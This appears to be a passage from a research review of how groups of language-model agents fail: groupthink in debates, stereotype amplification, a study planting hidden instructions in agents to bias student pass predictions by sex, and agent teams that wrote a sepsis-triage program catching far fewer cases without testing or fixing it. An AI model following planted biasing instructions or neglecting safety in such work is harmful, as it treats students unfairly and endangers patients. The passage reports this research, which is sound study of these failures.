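In *SLM-MUX*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied three small models from different companies that debated 500 competition mathematics problems and got 242 wrong. One language model analysed each failure, and another used the analysis to classify whether groupthink was the cause. The second model attributed 144 failures (59.5%) to groupthink and 79 to other causes. The remaining 19 had no usable classification.

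The instructions probably influenced this result. The first model was asked directly about groupthink and told not to focus on simple calculation mistakes, which are an obvious alternative explanation on a mathematics test. The debates scored 51.6%, below the 56.8% that the best of the three models scored alone, but the other two scored only 48.6% and 31.6% alone. Weak partners can lower a group's score even if no model defers to another.

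### Why the shares can't be pooled

Combining the cases behind the three shares (59.6%, 65% and 59.5%) gives 59.7%, but over 90% of those cases come from Pitre and colleagues, so the combined figure mostly reflects theirs.

The three figures also measure different things. Pitre and colleagues' debates received an average of 4.7 labels each, so a debate with premature consensus may also have had bad evidence or a misread question. Li and colleagues had to give each case a single category, and Wang and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about one cause. The failures came from different sources too, since Wang and colleagues used only small models and one mathematics test, while Li and colleagues included debates about images.

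The setup can affect how often groups fail. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for questions that require several pieces of evidence, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature consensus became rarer. Increasing the group from three agents to seven had no significant effect on the failure rate.

All three shares are percentages of failures, not of all debates. Of all the debates run, 26% in Pitre and colleagues' study failed with premature consensus, and 29% in Wang and colleagues' study were failures blamed on groupthink. Neither figure measures how often discussion causes an error, because the catalogues do not compare each failed debate with the same agents working without discussion.

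### Measuring bias inside the group

Pitre and colleagues list twelve earlier catalogues of failures in systems of agents, all from 2025 or 2026. In their judgement, only one of the twelve focused even partly on communication between agents, and three partly tracked how answers changed. The comparison favours their own study, but the dates show how recent this work is.

They also trained a program to warn of premature consensus one round before it begins, using only the pattern of answers and the agents' stated confidence. It caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. Since premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one, many correct warnings would interrupt a group that was heading for the right answer.

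To see where stereotypes come from, Nguyen and colleagues measure them in every round. They count conversations in which a stereotyped answer appears for the first time, and agents that adopt one that has already appeared. A third measure, amplification, compares the number of agents with a stereotyped answer in round $t$ with the number at the start:

$$\text{amplification}_t=\frac{\text{agents with a stereotyped answer in round }t}{\text{agents with a stereotyped answer at the start}}$$

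For Qwen2.5-7B in competitive debates, this ratio rose above 3. Its maximum depends on how many agents start with a stereotyped answer. If a quarter of them do, the ratio can reach 4, but if half do, it can only reach 2. A group that was badly biased from the start can therefore have a low ratio.

Wu and colleagues planted a bias so that they could follow its effect. Their agents predicted whether students would pass a course, and some had hidden instructions to favour one sex in borderline cases. The measure compares predicted failure rates with and without those instructions:

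$$\text{FBS}=(b_f-r_f)+(r_d-b_d)$$

Here $b$ is the rate without the instructions, $r$ is the rate with them, $f$ is the favoured group and $d$ is the other group. If the predicted failure rate falls from 30% to 20% for women and rises from 30% to 35% for men, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15.

In the largest system, one agent described patterns in the data and another made a prediction. A third decided the cases in which that prediction conflicted with a conventional statistical model. Wu and colleagues conclude that biasing all three agents has a larger effect than the separate effects added together. Their figures for mathematics students, with instructions to favour women, support this for only two of five models:

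| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The difference for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance. The difference for Gemini 3 is large, probably because an unbiased judge can reject a biased prediction when it conflicts with the statistical model, while a judge with the same hidden instructions is more likely to accept it.

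### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause of a group-level failure and tested ways to remove it. They compared a single agent, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models, with a team of nine copies: a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work among the coders, who couldn't contact one another. The agents worked on different parts of a task and didn't argue about the answer, so this wasn't a debate.

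In one task, they wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost in dollars of at least

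$$\frac{27\times4000+73\times500}{100}=1445.$$

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other.

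Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help because someone else might. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents.

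They then estimated how much of the safety gap these behaviours could explain. Across the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams for safety on a scale from 0 to 1. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the estimated difference was only 0.039, so the behaviours account for $(0.241-0.039)/0.241\approx84\%$ of the gap. This figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed. It had to support each label with a quotation, but it could still have searched for signs of neglect more thoroughly in the bad runs.

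The attempts to fix the problem are stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got which instructions. Making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change anyone's work, raised the safety score by 0.264. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility did not reliably close the gap, which suggests that a general reminder isn't enough. Code reviews and a group chat were unreliable too. Combining a safety lead with written safety requirements worked best, raising the score by 0.318. The written requirements also helped somewhat by themselves, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested the program no more often than before.

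Diffusion of responsibility explained the news task less well. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted consistently for part of the gap between teams and a single agent only when the teams ran on Opus 4.7. Combining a safety lead with a written document still brought teams on four of the five models to within a few points of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.
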